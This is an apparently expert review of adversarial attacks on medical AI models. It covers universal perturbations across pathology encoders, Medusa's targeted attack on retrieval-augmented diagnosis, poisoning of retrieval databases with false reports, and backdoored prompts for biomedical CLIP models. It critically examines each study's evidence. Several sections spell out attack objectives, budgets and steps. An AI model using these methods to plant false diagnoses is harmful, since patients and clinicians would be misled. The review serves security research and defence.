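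An attacker who doesn't know which encoder the victim uses can train the pattern on several. Wang and colleagues tried this by randomly picking a new surrogate from a fixed pool every eight steps. The resulting pattern damaged encoders in the pool much more than those outside it. As the pool grew, the damage became more even across the outside encoders but shrank for each encoder in the pool, probably because gradients from different encoders partly cancel, leaving only what they have in common.

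### How much is due to the size of the noise

A budget of 20/255 lets each value change by up to 7.8% of the full range, two and a half times the common limit of 8/255. Most embedding attacks on photographs used less noise, and their results on separately trained encoders were much less consistent. Many of the UTAP's values are at its limits, so its typical change could be up to three times the 6.4 levels that Pulfer and colleagues allowed in their noisier transfer tests. Its better transfer therefore can't be credited to the method alone.

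As Wang and colleagues raised the budget, accuracy fell steadily on all seven encoders and the noise became easier to see. They describe the attacked colorectal patches as almost indistinguishable from the originals but mention "clear visual perturbations" on a second collection of tumour images. They show sample images but don't report whether pathologists could pick out the altered ones.

To test whether the structure of the noise matters, Wang and colleagues replaced the pattern with random noise, drawing each value evenly from −20 to +20. Accuracy barely changed on any of the encoders. This is good evidence that the encoders tolerate ordinary noise of roughly this size, but the match isn't exact, because evenly distributed noise has a typical size of 11.5 levels, while a pattern with every value at its limit has a typical size of 20 and three times the energy. Shuffling the pixels of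 the finished pattern would be a stricter control. Still, the extra energy is unlikely to explain much of a fall from 97% to 12%.

The UTAP was far more effective than FGSM, which lowered accuracy to 67.2% on UNI2-h and 70.5% on Virchow2. But this comparison is less informative because FGSM is a one-step method and one of the simplest attacks. A comparison with AdvEncoder, which also looks for one pattern that works on every image, would better show what the new method adds.

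### Other organs and other classifiers

Wang and colleagues then added the pattern they had made on colorectal tissue to images from other sources. One test used six tumour types from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection that supplied none of the nine tissue classes. The preprint reports that accuracy fell by about 20% on all the encoders. The journal version reports drops of 16.1% to 51.6%, so some encoders lost much more accuracy than the preprint's figure suggests.

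The journal version also adds four datasets covering breast, stomach, lung and colon tissue. Accuracy fell as low as 14% on the stomach images and 22% on LC25000, the set of lung and colon images. LC25000 has five classes, so 22% is close to guessing.

Each dataset needs its own head, so a single pattern disrupted heads for several organs without any adjustment. This is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than damage to one classifier would be. But the heads worked on different images, so the results don't measure how often they fail together on the same image.

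Wang and colleagues found that the pattern spread the classifier's confidence fairly evenly over the wrong classes, rather than pushing images towards one diagnosis, and that the spread differed between encoders. In a two-dimensional projection, the attacked embeddings collapsed into a tight cluster. A linear head should give nearly the same output for every patch in such a cluster, which is compatible with the spread in confidence if the cluster lies where no class has a clear lead.

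Smooth muscle was harder to disrupt than other tissue. It has a dense, even texture with little fine detail, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this makes it less vulnerable to fine-grained noise.

### Patterns for one patch or one class

The same group also tried attacks that need more knowledge, all on UNI2-h with access to its classifier. A separate pattern for each patch reduced accuracy on those patches to zero, but the patterns barely affected other patches, where accuracy stayed at 95%. One pattern per tissue class reduced accuracy to 1.4% on the training patches and 29.8% on new patches of the same class.

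The UTAP reduced accuracy to 14.1% on its training patches and 12.3% on new ones. It did more harm to new patches than the class-specific patterns did, even though making it required neither the classifier nor the diagnosis. The class-specific attack maximised the classifier's error, which tends to overfit a pattern to its training images. Hiding half of the tiles at each step probably reduced this overfitting in the UTAP, though Wang and colleagues didn't test the class-specific attack with masking.

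### Similar features or similar design

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues argued that one pattern can work on so many independently trained encoders only if they have all learned to represent tissue in similar ways. If that is right, the weakness comes from pathology itself, and any good encoder might have it. But the encoders are also built similarly. *CellPath-Bench* (2026), a comparison of 30 models, lists UNI2, Virchow2, Prov-GigaPath, H-optimus-0 and H-optimus-1 as vision transformers with 14-pixel patches, all pretrained with DINOv2. A pattern could exploit this shared design and have little to do with tissue.

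Mishra and Lotter (2025) measured how similar the encoders' representations are in *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They took 10,000 tissue patches at a time and computed the distance between every pair of embeddings, about 50 million distances for each encoder. They then correlated how two encoders rank these distances. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

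A noise pattern made on UNI2-h reduced accuracy to 26% on Virchow2 and 49% on Prov-GigaPath. The opposite should have happened if similar representations made the attack transfer. UNI2's representations were most similar to Prov-GigaPath's, with a correlation of 0.555. Virchow2 was less similar to UNI2 than to any other pathology encoder, so their correlation must be below Virchow2's average of 0.42.

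The order fits the shared-design explanation. *CellPath-Bench* lists UNI2 and Virchow2 with the same architecture, ViT-H, and Prov-GigaPath with the larger ViT-G. But the comparison covers only two victims, and the resizing could account for the difference between them. Mishra and Lotter measured how encoders arrange clean images, but two encoders could arrange tissue quite differently and still react to the same noise in the same way.

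In the journal version, Wang and colleagues replaced the sentence about convergence with a two-part explanation. The first part is the patch grid. The pattern has visible lines along the boundaries of the 14-pixel tiles into which a transformer divides the image. These lines are suggestive, but the random mask used in training has the same tiles and might have produced some of them. The second part is the encoders' shared reliance on cell nuclei, which are very important in diagnosis. Much of the pattern looks like scattered dark nuclei, and Wang and colleagues think these false nuclei distract every encoder that has learned to detect real ones.

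The most useful new evidence comes from two convolutional networks, KimiaNet and CSCO, which have no patch grid at all. The preprint had left such models for future work. The pattern made on a transformer harmed both:

| Victim | Lung and colon images (LC25000) | TCGA tumours |
|---|---|---|
| KimiaNet | 92.75% → 46.89% | 87.21% → 57.51% |
| CSCO | 83.14% → 20.01% | 51.03% → 11.59% |

The patch grid therefore can't be the whole explanation, and neither can the rest of the transformer design, since these networks have no attention mechanism for the false nuclei to disrupt. Something in the noise harms quite different networks trained on tissue, and false nuclei are a reasonable candidate. Alternatively, these two networks may simply be fragile. The random-noise control seems to have covered only the transformer encoders, and convolutional networks have tended to be easier to attack in pathology.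 CSCO was also right on only about half of the clean TCGA images, so many of its correct answers may have been easy to overturn.

The pattern did far less harm to CONCH, a model trained on pathology images and captions, than to Virchow2. On the colorectal patches, CONCH's accuracy with a linear head fell from 95.6% to 78.9%. Its zero-shot accuracy fell from 79.1% to 69.8%. CONCH comes from the same laboratory as UNI2-h and is also a vision transformer, but *CellPath-Bench* lists it with 16-pixel patches and a different training method. The smaller drop is some evidence that the patch grid and training method matter, but CONCH also has its own preprocessing, so the comparison doesn't isolate those two factors either.

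These results suggest that the pattern exploits some features common to pathology models and works better when the victim is built like the surrogate. Two tests could probably separate these effects, though nobody appears to have published either. One is to shift the finished pattern by seven pixels, which would put its grid lines in the middle of the victim's patches but leave the false nuclei intact. The other is to make a pattern on the ordinary DINOv2, which has the same training method and patch size but learned from photographs, and try it on pathology encoders. If that pattern worked nearly as well, learning from tissue would have little to do with the weakness.

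### From single patches to a patient's slide

Nearly all of these results come from linear heads that classify the tissue in a single patch. Clinical questions usually concern a whole slide, and Liu and colleagues' white-box attacks on slide encoders don't show whether noise crafted on an independent encoder would transfer to them.

Wang and colleagues ran one test at this level, adding noise to every patch given to SlideChat, a vision-language model that answers questions about slides. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6% on oestrogen receptor status, which helps guide breast cancer treatment, and from 70.4% to 61.2% on progesterone receptor status. Across all questions, it fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that combining many patches doesn't smooth out the damage. The smaller overall drop suggests that the damage varies between questions, though accuracy that started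 at 54% also had less room to fall.

Wang and colleagues made the noise for this test on CONCH, the encoder SlideChat uses to embed its patches, so this was also not a transfer attack. There is still no published result for a UTAP made on one encoder and tested against a slide-level model built on another.

Wang and colleagues also added the noise after the software had cut the slide into patches, so the pattern always lined up exactly with the patch. An attacker who altered the stored slide would have to know where the software would cut and at what magnification, or accept that the pattern would be shifted and rescaled. They suggest that an attacker could alter the image file in storage or transmission, or make coverslips with tiny structures that the scanner records along with the tissue, but they didn't try either method. The coverslip method seems much harder, because the attacker couldn't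 control how the glass lies on the slide.

No other group appears to have repeated, extended or disputed these results, so the evidence for transfer between independent pathology encoders comes from one laboratory. The attack needs only public encoders, 900 public images and 15 minutes of computing, so an independent check would require few resources.

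## Attacks on biomedical CLIP models and the retrieval systems built on them

A biomedical CLIP model places images and text in one embedding space, so an attacker can alter an image to move its embedding toward that of a chosen text. To make BiomedCLIP treat a healthy chest X-ray as pneumonia, an attacker can use the embedding of a pneumonia report as the target, without needing a picture of pneumonia or a classification head.

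Such an attack can do the most damage in retrieval systems, which use the shared space to find documents for a medical VLM to read before it answers.

### From a scan to a stack of reports

Developers add retrieval because VLMs sometimes invent findings, and a few relevant reports can keep them closer to the facts. The procedure is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and a typical medical version works like this:

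1. In advance, the text encoder $T$ embeds every report $r_j$ in a database.
2. When a user submits a scan $x$, the image encoder $E$ embeds it.
3. The system computes the cosine similarity $\cos(E(x), T(r_j))$ for every report and keeps the $k$ reports with the highest values.
4. It pastes those reports into the VLM's prompt, and the VLM writes its answer.

Retrieval seems to improve accuracy. In tests reported in *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), LLaVA-Med was 72.1% accurate at recognising pneumonia without retrieval, 81.9% with BiomedCLIP as the retriever and 85.4% with MONET, another medical image-text model.

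But the choice of reports can depend on very small differences. Suppose the system keeps the five reports most similar to the scan, the fifth has a similarity of 0.42, and the closest pneumonia report has 0.40. An attacker who raises the pneumonia report's similarity by slightly more than 0.02, without raising the others, gets that report into the VLM's prompt, even if the VLM itself is working perfectly.

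### The first attacks had the model's weights

PLIP is a CLIP model for pathology, trained on 208,414 captioned images collected through medical Twitter. *Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack Against a Multimodal Vision Language Model* (2024) describes the first successful attack on a pathology model of this kind. The attack used targeted PGD with PLIP's own weights on 7,180 patches of colorectal tissue, and after ten steps PLIP classified every patch as the tissue type the attacker had chosen. The paper mentions similar weaknesses in BiomedCLIP without giving figures, and it does not test whether a perturbation made on one model fools the other.

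A later benchmark, *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025), makes these models look much more robust. It applied FGSM to PLIP, BiomedCLIP, CONCH and QuiltNet, a pathology model similar to PLIP. Accuracy fell by up to 14% at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and up to 20% at 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, those budgets are about 26/255 and 77/255, which are large for such small drops in accuracy. The drops are probably small because FGSM takes only one step, so they reflect the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the models.

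### Pulling a healthy scan towards pneumonia

Medusa is a transfer attack on the retriever. The attacker alters a normal chest X-ray so that a CLIP model they can't inspect retrieves pneumonia reports for it and the VLM then diagnoses pneumonia. Shang and colleagues suggest that someone might do this to fabricate evidence of a misdiagnosis and claim compensation.

The attacker starts with the scan's true report, whose embedding is $t_0$, and a set of $K$ pneumonia reports with embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_K$. If $v = E(x+\delta)$ is the embedding of the altered scan, they look for the perturbation that minimises

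$$\mathcal L = -\log \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)/\tau} + e^{\cos(v,\,t_0)/\tau}}.$$

The fraction is the pneumonia reports' share of the total similarity. The loss is large when the scan is close to its own report and approaches zero as the pneumonia reports' share approaches one. This is roughly the loss used to train CLIP models, with the wrong captions in place of the right one.

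The constant $\tau$ is 0.07, so small changes in similarity change the loss a lot. With a single pneumonia report, for example, the clean scan might have a similarity of 0.44 to its own report and 0.30 to the pneumonia report. The gap of 0.14 is twice $\tau$, so the pneumonia report's share is $e^{-2}/(1+e^{-2})$, or 12%. If the attacker swaps the two similarities, the share rises to 88% and the loss falls from 2.13 to 0.13.

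Shang and colleagues took their test scans from outside the database, so the scan's own report isn't in it. Pushing the scan away from that report helps the attack only to the extent that the report resembles the normal reports the retriever would otherwise fetch.

### Making the perturbation work on an unseen retriever

Minimising this loss on one surrogate might produce a perturbation that works only on that model, so Medusa averages the loss over four surrogates. Three are medical image-text models (MedCLIP, MGVLA and LoVT), and the fourth is an ordinary CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. Shang and colleagues include the ordinary model because the medical ones learned from narrow datasets, and they expect a general-purpose model's features to be more stable.

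They also add a penalty for disagreement between the surrogates. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on surrogate $j$ and $\bar g$ is the average of these gradients over the $n$ surrogates, the attacker minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathcal L_j + \lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|g_j-\bar g\|^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

If two surrogates have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Each gradient is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the average, so the penalty is 0.5 before multiplication by $\lambda$. If both gradients were $(1, 0)$, the penalty would be zero. The idea comes from invariant risk minimisation, a training method that favours patterns that hold in several environments, which here are the surrogates.

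This penalty compares gradients number by number, which can't measure agreement in any obvious sense, because Shang and colleagues take each gradient with respect to the surrogate's embedding $v$, not the pixels. The pixels are the same for every surrogate, but the axes of two separately trained embedding spaces are unrelated, so the 40th number in one gradient has no counterpart in the other. The spaces may not even have the same number of dimensions.

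The penalty might still help by accident. If the gradients are orthogonal, as they roughly would be for unrelated axes, the penalty equals $(1-1/n)$ times their average squared length. Minimising it then favours perturbations where all the gradients are small, and with this loss the gradients shrink once the attack has clearly succeeded.

The attacker splits the surrogates into two groups and optimises the perturbation in two loops. In the inner loop, they take momentum steps of 1/255 that lower the averaged loss and the penalty on the first group. In the outer loop, they refine the perturbation on the second group to correct any overfitting to the models used so far. Shang and colleagues call the second group held-out, but the attacker takes gradient steps on it too, so its models also serve as surrogates.

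The attack used five inner and 100 outer iterations. The pseudocode runs the loops one after the other, with five steps with the penalty and then 100 without it, but the names "inner" and "outer" suggest that the inner loop repeats in every round of the outer one. If the loops run in sequence, the five penalized steps can move each pixel by at most 5/255, and the next 100 could easily overwrite that change.

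### Results on 100 chest X-rays

The attacked systems used PMC-CLIP, MONET or BiomedCLIP to retrieve five reports from a database of 1,000 pneumonia reports and 1,000 normal ones. Either LLaVA-Med or the general-purpose LLaVA then wrote the final report. The attack counted as successful if another language model, DeepSeek, classified the final report as a pneumonia diagnosis. On a separate sample of 500 reports, DeepSeek's classifications matched the majority view of three medically trained annotators 96.6% of the time.

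The table gives success rates with LLaVA-Med for Medusa and for SVRE, an older method that also combines several surrogates.

| Budget | PMC-CLIP: Medusa | PMC-CLIP: SVRE | MONET: Medusa | MONET: SVRE | BiomedCLIP: Medusa | BiomedCLIP: SVRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98% | 95% | 14% | 4% | 48% | 27% |
| 4/255 | 95% | 97% | 35% | 5% | 53% | 25% |
| 8/255 | 98% | 93% | 63% | 2% | 66% | 27% |
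| 16/255 | 98% | 99% | 57% | 0% | 76% | 30% |
| 32/255 | 99% | 98% | 87% | 10% | 93% | 39% |

At the common limit of 8/255, Medusa made the system report pneumonia for about two-thirds of healthy patients when MONET or BiomedCLIP was the retriever. With LLaVA, the rates were similar, at 62% and 57%. In a second experiment, where the target was edema (fluid in the lungs), the success rates with LLaVA-Med were 52% and 68%. Shang and colleagues also put four defences in front of the system, which lowered the success rate but not to zero.

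Medusa reports an average success rate of over 90%, but this holds only at the largest perturbation budget, 32/255. With LLaVA-Med, the average over the three retrievers is 93% at that budget and 76% at 8/255. With LLaVA, it is 82% even at 32/255. A change of 32 levels per pixel is an eighth of the full range and would probably show on the smooth grey areas of an X-ray.

Some of the successes might not deceive a radiologist either. In one sample report, produced at 32/255, the system diagnoses pneumonia in both lungs and then describes the lungs as clear. DeepSeek was instructed to count any definite sign of pneumonia, so this contradictory report counted as a success.

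It is also unclear which version of the scan the VLM received. Shang and colleagues write that the system combines the retrieved reports with the "original image", which could mean the scan as the user submitted it or the scan before the attack. In practice, an attacker would submit only one file, so the VLM would receive the altered scan. If the VLM in these tests received the clean scan, the false reports alone were enough to override what the scan showed.

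### Why the older methods did so badly

The rise from 2% to 63% on MONET may overstate the advance in transfer, because the two methods had different goals. As adapted for this experiment, SVRE only pushes the scan away from its own report and has no pneumonia target. The same is true of ENS, the other older method in the comparison, which succeeded on 2% of scans with MONET and 31% with BiomedCLIP at 8/255. The comparison still judges these untargeted attacks by a targeted standard. A scan that has moved away from its own report may land near a different normal report, since half of the database consists of normal reports.

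The experiments with parts of Medusa removed fit this reading. At 8/255 with LLaVA-Med:

| Version of Medusa | MONET | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63% | 66% |
| Without the disagreement penalty | 58% | 59% |
| Without the general-purpose surrogate | 62% | 63% |
| Without either | 51% | 55% |

Even with both additions removed, Medusa succeeds on 51% of scans with MONET, so the additions account for only a small part of its lead over SVRE. Most of the rest probably comes from having a target, although the two loops could also contribute. Giving SVRE the same pneumonia target would have shown how much of the lead comes from Medusa's way of combining surrogates.

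### Which models the attacker had

Shang and colleagues describe the surrogates in two ways. In one description, the attacker uses MedCLIP, MGVLA, LoVT and ordinary CLIP, none of which serves as a retriever. In the other, three models take turns as the victim, while the other two and ordinary CLIP act as surrogates. For the older methods, they give PMC-CLIP as an example of the model left out, which implies that the other retrievers were among the surrogates.

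Under both descriptions, the attacker builds the attack without using the victim model, so the results count as transfer to independent models. But if the models take turns as the victim, an attack on PMC-CLIP would use BiomedCLIP as a surrogate, and those two are less independent because both were trained on articles from the same archive.

Shang and colleagues call the surrogates' architectures completely different from the retrievers', but they list PMC-CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, the same as three of the four surrogates. They also list BiomedCLIP with the larger ViT-L/14, but its public release uses ViT-B/16. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check these details in the released code.

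### The trouble with PMC-CLIP

The attack success rates on PMC-CLIP are suspiciously high. With LLaVA-Med, every method succeeded on at least 95% of scans at 2/255, even the two that don't target pneumonia, and sixteen times as much noise made almost no difference. Shang and colleagues conclude that PMC-CLIP is extremely fragile, but the system built on it may have already reported pneumonia for many of these scans before they were altered.

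The paper keeps only scans that "the MMED-RAG system" classified as normal, but it doesn't name the retriever used for this screening. If every scan had to be classified as normal with PMC-CLIP as the retriever, the attack must have caused the false diagnoses. If the screening used another retriever, the rate of false alarms on the clean scans could still have been high with PMC-CLIP.

Their figures for normal use put a rough limit on this explanation. With PMC-CLIP and LLaVA-Med, accuracy on the pneumonia task was 78.4% and the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.807. If F1 treats pneumonia as the positive class, the system raised false alarms on at most about 39% of healthy scans, whatever the share of pneumonia cases. That is far below 95%, so unless the 100 test scans were unusual, some of the effect must come from the noise.

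Shang and colleagues could settle this with a clean-image control. They would run the same 100 scans, unaltered, through each combination of retriever and VLM, have DeepSeek judge the reports in the same way, and publish the share that diagnose pneumonia. If the share were near 95% for PMC-CLIP, the attack would have had no effect there. If it were near zero, a second run with random noise of 2/255 would show whether PMC-CLIP fails only under a carefully designed perturbation or also under random noise.

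The same control would help with BiomedCLIP. The two older methods succeeded on 25% to 31% of scans at every budget up to 16/255, with no upward trend, which is what a constant rate of false alarms would look like. Medusa's 66% may include some of these. MONET provides the best evidence that the attack transfers, because the older methods stayed at 5% or below over the same range while Medusa climbed from 14% to 57%, with a peak of 63% at 8/255. (The dip after the peak amounts to six scans out of 100 and may be chance.)

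### Planting a document in the database

An attacker who can't alter the patient's scan may be able to add false records to the database the model retrieves from. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, assume a hospital database that accepts contributions from users, and add false image-report pairs to it. One of their methods optimises a single synthetic X-ray to be similar to many clinical questions, so that the retriever fetches it often. On one set of chest X-rays, their strongest combination of poisoned images and text lowered LLaVA-Med's F1 score from 58.0 to 47.1.

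In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attack systems that compare a patient's image with stored images and read the reports attached to the closest ones. The attacker doesn't know which patients' images the system will receive, but chest X-rays look much alike, so their embeddings form dense clusters. The attacker sorts a sample of X-rays into 40 clusters, takes one new image for each and uses PGD to move its embedding towards the cluster's centre, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The attacker then plants each image among the stored ones with a subtly false report, for example one that describes an acute finding as chronic.

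In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, this raised the share of queries that returned a particular planted image among the top five results from 0.01% to 5%. The damage to the final answers was modest, with an average loss of 8.78% across tasks. Planted images make up less than 1% of the database, and they can do harm only when the system retrieves them.

Yang and colleagues argue that their clusters reflect the images more than any one model, so the method should carry over to other settings. Their main experiments don't test this by planting an image made using one retriever in a system that uses another. When the attacker lacks the retriever's weights, the attack estimates gradients by querying the retriever, which worked about as well as having the weights. All the retrievers were general-purpose models, although one was SigLIP, the model MedSigLIP is based on.

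### A poisoned prompt that moves between models

The most direct results on transfer between biomedical CLIP models come from backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden flaw that leaves a model working normally until an image contains a particular trigger. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker prepares a backdoor on one model and uses it on another in *BAPLe++*.

The backdoor is in the text prompt. Zero-shot classification accuracy depends on the wording of the sentence for each diagnosis. In prompt learning, developers replace the handwritten words with a short list of trainable numbers $p$, placed in front of each diagnosis's name. They train $p$ on a few dozen images per class and leave both encoders frozen. The resulting file is small and easy for hospitals to share. A hospital might download one from a public repository or order one from a contractor.

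Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, showed how an attacker can poison such a prompt. The attacker trains it together with a noise pattern $\delta$ by minimising

$$\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{clean}} \mathcal L\big(f(x;p),\,y\big) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} \mathcal L\big(f(B(x);p),\,c\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255,$$

where $f$ is the frozen model, $c$ is the diagnosis the attacker has chosen, and $B(x)$ adds the noise and pastes a patch of 24 by 24 pixels into a corner. The first sum keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary images. The second makes it answer $c$ whenever the trigger is present.

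This attacker has much more power than Medusa's, because they supply part of the victim as well as altering the image. When Khan and colleagues repeated the attack on the model the prompt was made for, at least 95% of triggered images got the chosen diagnosis in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations.

To measure transfer, they applied the prompt and trigger from a source model, unchanged, to a target model. Their backdoor accuracy difference (BAD) is the success rate of a backdoor made on the target minus that of the transferred backdoor. If a backdoor made on the target works on 98% of images and the transferred one on 90%, the BAD is 0.08. The clean accuracy difference (CAD) is the accuracy on ordinary images that the target loses by using the transferred prompt instead of its own. Both would be zero for a backdoor that transferred perfectly.

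| Models | Images | Transfer of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP to BiomedCLIP | Chest X-rays | Almost complete (BAD below 0.1) |
| BiomedCLIP to MedCLIP | Chest X-rays | Considerably weaker |
| PLIP and QuiltNet, either direction | Pathology | Similar both ways; BAD near zero on DigestPath, weakest transfer on Kather |

A backdoor made on BiomedCLIP itself works on at least 99.6% of triggered X-rays in each of the three datasets. A BAD below 0.1 therefore means that the backdoor from MedCLIP still worked at least about 90% of the time.

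The two directions may differ mainly because BiomedCLIP seems much easier to backdoor with X-rays, not because of how similar the models are. BadNets, an old method that uses a fixed patch and no learned noise, succeeded on 94% to 100% of images when applied directly to BiomedCLIP, but on only 28% to 51% with MedCLIP. Almost any trigger might therefore work well on BiomedCLIP, whichever model it was made on.

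For PLIP and QuiltNet, similarity is a more natural explanation. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) describes both as CLIP models with ViT-B/32 image encoders, trained on different collections of pathology images and text. Both also seem to have started from OpenAI's public CLIP weights, which would make them closely related. A learned prompt consists of numbers meant for one text encoder, so it is more likely to have the same effect on a closely related encoder.

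The result on DigestPath, a set of images for detecting tumours of the digestive system, is harder to interpret. The backdoor's success rate hardly changed, but the transferred prompt substantially reduced accuracy on clean images. Perhaps the prompt no longer worked properly in the new model and favoured the attacker's diagnosis for every image, with or without the trigger. In that case, the high success rate would not reflect a working backdoor. As with Medusa, the paper does not report how often the victim model gives the attacker's answer for clean images, which is needed to check this explanation.

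The trigger's visible patch complicates the results further. Hanif and colleagues tested the parts of the trigger separately on PLIP, where the patch alone succeeded on 83% of images, the noise alone on 94% and both together on 99.9%. Khan and colleagues don't separate them in their transfer tests, so a patch that any model can see may account for part of the transfer. They also always move the prompt along with the trigger. (They propose a way to repair poisoned prompts too.)

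A simpler experiment would be to make a perturbation on one biomedical CLIP model and test it on each of the others, with every victim using its own clean prompt. Wang and colleagues did this for seven pathology encoders, but no one appears to have done it for BiomedCLIP, PMC-CLIP, MedCLIP, PLIP and QuiltNet, although the weights of all five are public.

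## Attacks on medical models that answer in words

A medical VLM can misinterpret an altered scan even without a retrieval system, because its language model receives the scan only through an image encoder. If an attacker changes the encoder's output, the language model receives a false representation of the scan and may write a false report. Several teams have tried this with perturbations made on public CLIP models. The attacks often change the victim model's text, but it is hard to say how often they cause a wrong diagnosis, because a report can be wrong in many ways and each team scores it differently.

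### From the encoder to the written answer

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, express a VLM's answer to a question $q$ about an image $x$ in terms of its encoder $E$, connecting layer $g$ and language model $F$:

$$y = F\big(g(E(x)),\ q\big).$$

A perturbation made on a surrogate must therefore move the victim's embedding, even if the victim has a different encoder, and the moved embedding must then change the words of the answer. When the attacker has the victim's encoder, moving the embedding is easy, and the attack can ruin nearly every answer, as Loughzali and colleagues found with the version of LLaVA-Med built on MedITok.

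Zhang and colleagues tested both stages on photographs. Their attack has GPT-4o caption the image, finds the regions that the caption depends on and concentrates the noise there. It counts as a success if another VLM, looking at the clean photograph, decides that the victim's new caption doesn't fit. These are the results against LLaVA:

| Surrogate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LLaVA's own encoder) | 55.4% |
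| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 34.2% |
| DINOv2 | 19.6% |

Even with LLaVA's own encoder, the attack fails almost half the time. It succeeds over a third less often when the attacker uses another CLIP model or SigLIP instead, and nearly two-thirds less often with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. Against OpenFlamingo, which also uses CLIP ViT-L/14, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of photographs. The comparison is rough because OpenFlamingo is a weaker model that makes many mistakes without any attack, but it suggests that the attack's success depends a lot on how the model processes the encoder's output.

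One reason may be that the language model relies on different parts of the image from those the encoder emphasises. Zhang and colleagues compared the 20% of patches most important to CLIP ViT-L/14 with the 20% most important to LLaVA when it generates text. The two sets had an IoU of 0.112, and two random sets of that size would have an IoU of about 0.11, so an attacker could learn almost nothing about LLaVA's most important patches from the encoder's.

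Attacks transfer much better when they use several surrogates. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 16.6% of photographs with one surrogate and on 80.0% with three CLIP models and random changes to the input at each step.

An attacker may also not know what question the clinician will ask. *SPARTA* (Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) optimises a perturbation while a text prompt is learned to counter it, so that the attack works across many questions. It succeeded 67% of the time on average across three medical VLMs, compared with 62% for the baseline. This is transfer between questions put to the same model, not between models.

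### Writing a false finding into the background

MedFocusLeak, the attack described in *When Background Matters*, tries to change the diagnosis without touching the part of the scan that a doctor would look at. It works as follows:

1. A GPT model edits a few words in the scan's findings, for example "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate". The false findings still describe the same type of scan.
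2. The attacker prints the false findings on a blank white image, then adjusts the picture and the wording in turn. The result is the target image.
3. MedSAM outlines the region that matters for the diagnosis. The attacker picks the ten largest square patches outside it and leaves every other pixel alone.
4. Over 300 steps of 1/255, within a budget of 16/255, the attacker changes those patches so that random crops of the scan get embeddings close to the target image's.

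The surrogates are four general-purpose CLIP models, three from OpenAI and a larger one from the non-profit LAION. If $B$ is a mask with 1 in the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere, $\tau$ is a random crop and $x_t$ is the target image, the attacker minimises

$$-\cos\Big(E\big(\tau(x + B\odot\delta)\big),\ E\big(\tau(x_t)\big)\Big) + \lambda\,\log\frac{A_{fg}}{A_{bg}},$$

averaged over crops and surrogates. The second term is there because a VLM might ignore the background. $A_{fg}$ is the total attention the model pays to the diagnostic region and $A_{bg}$ the attention it pays to the altered patches. If the split is 0.8 to 0.2, the logarithm is 1.39. If the attacker shifts it to 0.4 and 0.6, the logarithm falls to −0.41.

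Some details of the method are unclear. The attention weights come from a block where image and text features mix, but CLIP has no such block because it encodes images and text separately and compares only the final embeddings. The attention must come from another model, which the paper doesn't name. The formula for adjusting the target image also makes its features more like the clean scan's, although the text describes this step as disrupting them. Anyone reproducing the attack would need to check the code.

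MedFocusLeak was tested on 1,000 images, covering X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound, mammography and skin photographs. The victim models were two general open models (InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL), two medical ones (BioMedLlama-Vision and MedVLM-R1) and two proprietary ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5). Each model wrote about the clean and altered versions of each image in response to the same prompt.

### What the score for a false report measures

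A language model, which the paper calls GPT 4.0, compared the two reports and gave each pair a score from 0 to 1. The averages were:

| Victim | Best earlier attack | MedFocusLeak |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.41 | about 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | about 0.48 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.35 | about 0.39 |

It would be easy to read 0.79 as "79% of reports were wrong", but the score is not an error rate. The judge's instructions set out a scale:

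- 0.9 to 1.0: a critical diagnostic detail has changed and the report is still plausible.
- 0.7 to 0.8: a less critical detail has changed.
- 0.4 to 0.6: the change is minor, ambiguous or possibly just a rewording.
- 0.2 to 0.3: nothing meaningful has changed.
- 0.0 to 0.1: the report describes a different type of scan or adds unrelated findings.

An average of 0.48 can result from very different outcomes. If four reports in ten score 0.9 and the other six score 0.2, the average is 0.48 and the attack has caused four serious errors. The average could also be 0.48 if all ten score between 0.4 and 0.6, without one clear misdiagnosis.

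The scale also penalises attacks that disrupt the model too much. If a model mistakes a chest X-ray for a photograph of a street, the judge should score its report lower than one the attack hasn't changed at all. This is reasonable if the aim is to find errors that a doctor might believe, but the score can't rank attacks by how much they disrupt the model. FOA-Attack, one of the earlier methods, scored only 0.06 to 0.08 on GPT-5 across the six types of scan, which on this scale means that GPT-5 must have been writing about the wrong things.

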